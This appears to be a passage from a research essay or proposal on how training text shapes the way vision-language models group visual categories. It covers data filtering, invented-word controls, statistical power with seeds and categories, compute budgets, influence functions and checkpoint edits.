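Filters can miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences like "There are few cars" from up to 5.6 billion tokens of text, yet their larger models still did well on the pattern, and they suspect that the filter missed some examples. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), researchers tried to hide facts from a model that was learning Persian. The model scored 30.1% when they removed sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, and 24.4% when they removed every sentence that mentioned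 the fact's subject. The second score was about the same as the English base model's.

For dogs, the rewriting program would have to handle "puppy", "kennel" and "dog-eared" as well as "dog". One precaution is to change too much rather than too little, then check a sample by hand, as in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). Misra and Mahowald took another precaution. They assumed that they had missed 300 examples, deliberately left 300 scrambled phrases in the text to see whether so few could matter, and found that their conclusions held.

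Some indirect evidence should stay in the training text. For example, spaniels and terriers both bark. That is a fact about the world, so removing it would take out more than information about how people categorize. The word "kennel" is harder to classify, because kennels exist but people also use the word in a way that groups all breeds together. The researchers would have to decide how to handle such cases before training.

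Rewriting the text also changes word frequencies and makes it stranger. A useful control would replace each basic name with its own invented word, leaving the groups intact. In the Persian experiment, the researchers removed a similar amount of unrelated text as a control, and accuracy hardly changed.

The biggest risk is that the models fail to learn the invented groups. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) taught simple learning programs invented words using image vectors from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, with five example pictures per word. Choosing among three words, the programs named new pictures correctly 94% of the time when each word covered one natural category, 85% when words joined two similar categories, and 53% when they joined very different ones (guessing would give 33%). Distance in the image vectors predicted these difficulties, and adding distance in WordNet did not improve the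 prediction.

A model that never learned "tal" would group pictures by appearance, and this would look like support for the convergence view. The researchers should therefore set a minimum naming accuracy in advance and interpret the groupings only for words that meet it. The invented words should range from ones that group similar things, as "dog" does, to ones that group very different things, as "tal" does.

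### How many categories and models

The units of analysis should be categories and training seeds (the random numbers that set a model's starting weights), rather than individual pictures, which were the units Sawyer and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues trained with three seeds and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between hypernyms and between runs.

Suppose the outcome is the change in a grouping score between two texts, in percentage points. With C categories and S seeds, the standard error of the average change is

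√[σ_c²/C + σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(C × S)],

where σ_c is how much the true change varies between categories, σ_s how much it varies between seeds, and σ_e the remaining noise. If these are 20, 5 and 10 points, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a change about 2.8 times the standard error:

| Categories | Seeds | Standard error | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 60 | 3 | 3.9 | 11 |
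| 60 | 5 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 60 | 8 | 3.2 | 9 |

The three variations are guesses, and a pilot study would have to measure them. More pictures per category would reduce only part of σ_e, which matters little here.

Some tests can reach a much smaller p-value with eight seeds than with five. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, compared five pairs of models and calculated how often randomly assigning signs to the differences would produce an average as large. Even when all five differences point the same way, the smallest possible p is 1/2⁵, or 1/32, compared with 1/256 for eight seeds.

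Training on three texts with eight seeds each requires 24 models. With 60 categories, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points. The margin matters because the convergence view predicts no change, and a non-significant result from a small experiment wouldn't support that prediction. With this margin, a measured change of 1 point would at least rule out a change of 10.

### Whether small models could learn enough

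Dai and colleagues retrained well over 200 language models of about 67 million parameters each, and Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours. VLMs need more compute, but university groups have trained small ones from scratch. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a language model of 1.1 billion parameters with an image encoder of 300 million and trained both on recordings from cameras worn by infants, including 768,000 image-utterance pairs. The group's earlier model, from *BabyVLM* (Wang, Chandra and Liu, 2025), was trained on 67,000 pairs and could hardly give free-form answers, so a naming experiment probably needs the larger scale. *BabyVLM* also set a precedent for rewriting existing data by turning it into simpler, child-directed text.

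The encoder probably needs far more pictures than the rest of the model. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children to link words to vectors from frozen encoders. With a DINOv3 encoder trained on 1.7 billion internet images, the system chose the right picture out of four 81.6% of the time. It did much worse with encoders trained only on the children's video. Accuracy rose to 88.8% when the researchers kept only the roughly 10% of utterances that referred to something visible, so the accuracy of captions may matter more than their number.

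The researchers could therefore train one large encoder without text, or reuse DINOv2, and spend most of their budget on the 24 backbones. They should measure the encoder's groupings before any text training. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports that clusters in image-only networks correspond to broad word categories, so the encoder's groupings would already partly match human categories.

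### A mixed result

Suppose all the models learn to use the words in their text and that, with pictures alone, the ordinary models pair two breeds of dog rather than a dog and a cat 86% of the time, while the subordinate models do so 72% of the time. In the invented language, words that group similar things make the models pair those things 10 points more often, but words like "tal" add only 2 points. The margin of error is 6 points throughout. When the question includes the names, the models taught the invented language extend a new property from one tal to another 25 points more often than the ordinary models do.

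The 14-point fall would support the inheritance view for how finely a model divides things that look alike. The result for "tal" would fit the word-use view, since the model uses the word and draws inferences from it but doesn't group the pictures by it. The difference between 10 and 2 points would suggest that images limit which groupings text can create, which would fit a moderate convergence view. To test that difference properly, the researchers would have to compare the two kinds of word directly. They should also check that the models learned both kinds equally well, because weak learning of "tal" could produce the same pattern.

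In this case, no single view would be entirely right. Text would influence category boundaries within limits set by appearance. When a word covered very different things, a model's use of the word would be poor evidence of how the model groups them.

### Cheaper partial tests

The easiest test with existing models is to count names in open training data. Molmo's developers released its caption data, so for each category in the naming study, researchers could compare how often the captions and Molmo use a general name, such as "dog", or a more specific one, such as a breed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that language models answer factual questions more accurately when the entities in the question and answer appear together more often in the training text.

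A match between counts and answers would not prove much, since useful categories also tend to have common names. Categories where captions favor an unusual level would be the most informative. The counts would also leave out the text used to train Molmo's language backbone, because that text isn't public.

A second approach traces an answer back to particular training examples. Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on a test item z′ would change if training had given less weight to an example z:

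influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Each ∇L lists how much a small change to each of the model's parameters would change its error on that item. H describes how the overall training error curves around the final parameters. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. A training example has a large influence if learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also changes the model's error on the test item. For a picture of a spaniel, researchers could look for captions that favor "dog" over "spaniel".

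Sindlinger and colleagues checked this method against models retrained on filtered text. On average, it scored examples of the right kind higher, but its reliability varied widely. Up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were direct examples for one grammatical pattern, compared with at most 30% for another and 35% for facts. For facts traced in a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things involved. A trace of "dog" might similarly return any caption that mentions a dog, whether or not that caption affects the choice of level.

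Tracing works better for choosing which text to remove. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples of the pattern, then retrained the models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed similar random sentences. Removing sentences chosen for shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less. Both studies used small text-only models, so the method is still unproven for captions.

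Finally, researchers can compare checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If a VLM already grouped spaniels with terriers before it could name either, learning the names couldn't have caused the grouping. If the grouping became stronger only after the model learned the names, that would be weak evidence for inheritance, because many other things change during training. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studies how language models come to extend properties to related things during pretraining, using both invented things and invented properties.

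In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) return to a saved checkpoint, edit the next batch of training documents, repeat that part of training and compare the result with the original model. For a VLM, researchers could return to the start of the caption stage and replace "dog" with breed names in the captions. This takes much less compute than training from scratch, though it requires the original data order and the saved state of the training program. A change in the model's groupings would be good evidence that captions affect them. But because the backbone would already have been trained on ordinary text, finding no change would be only weak evidence about the influence of text as a whole.
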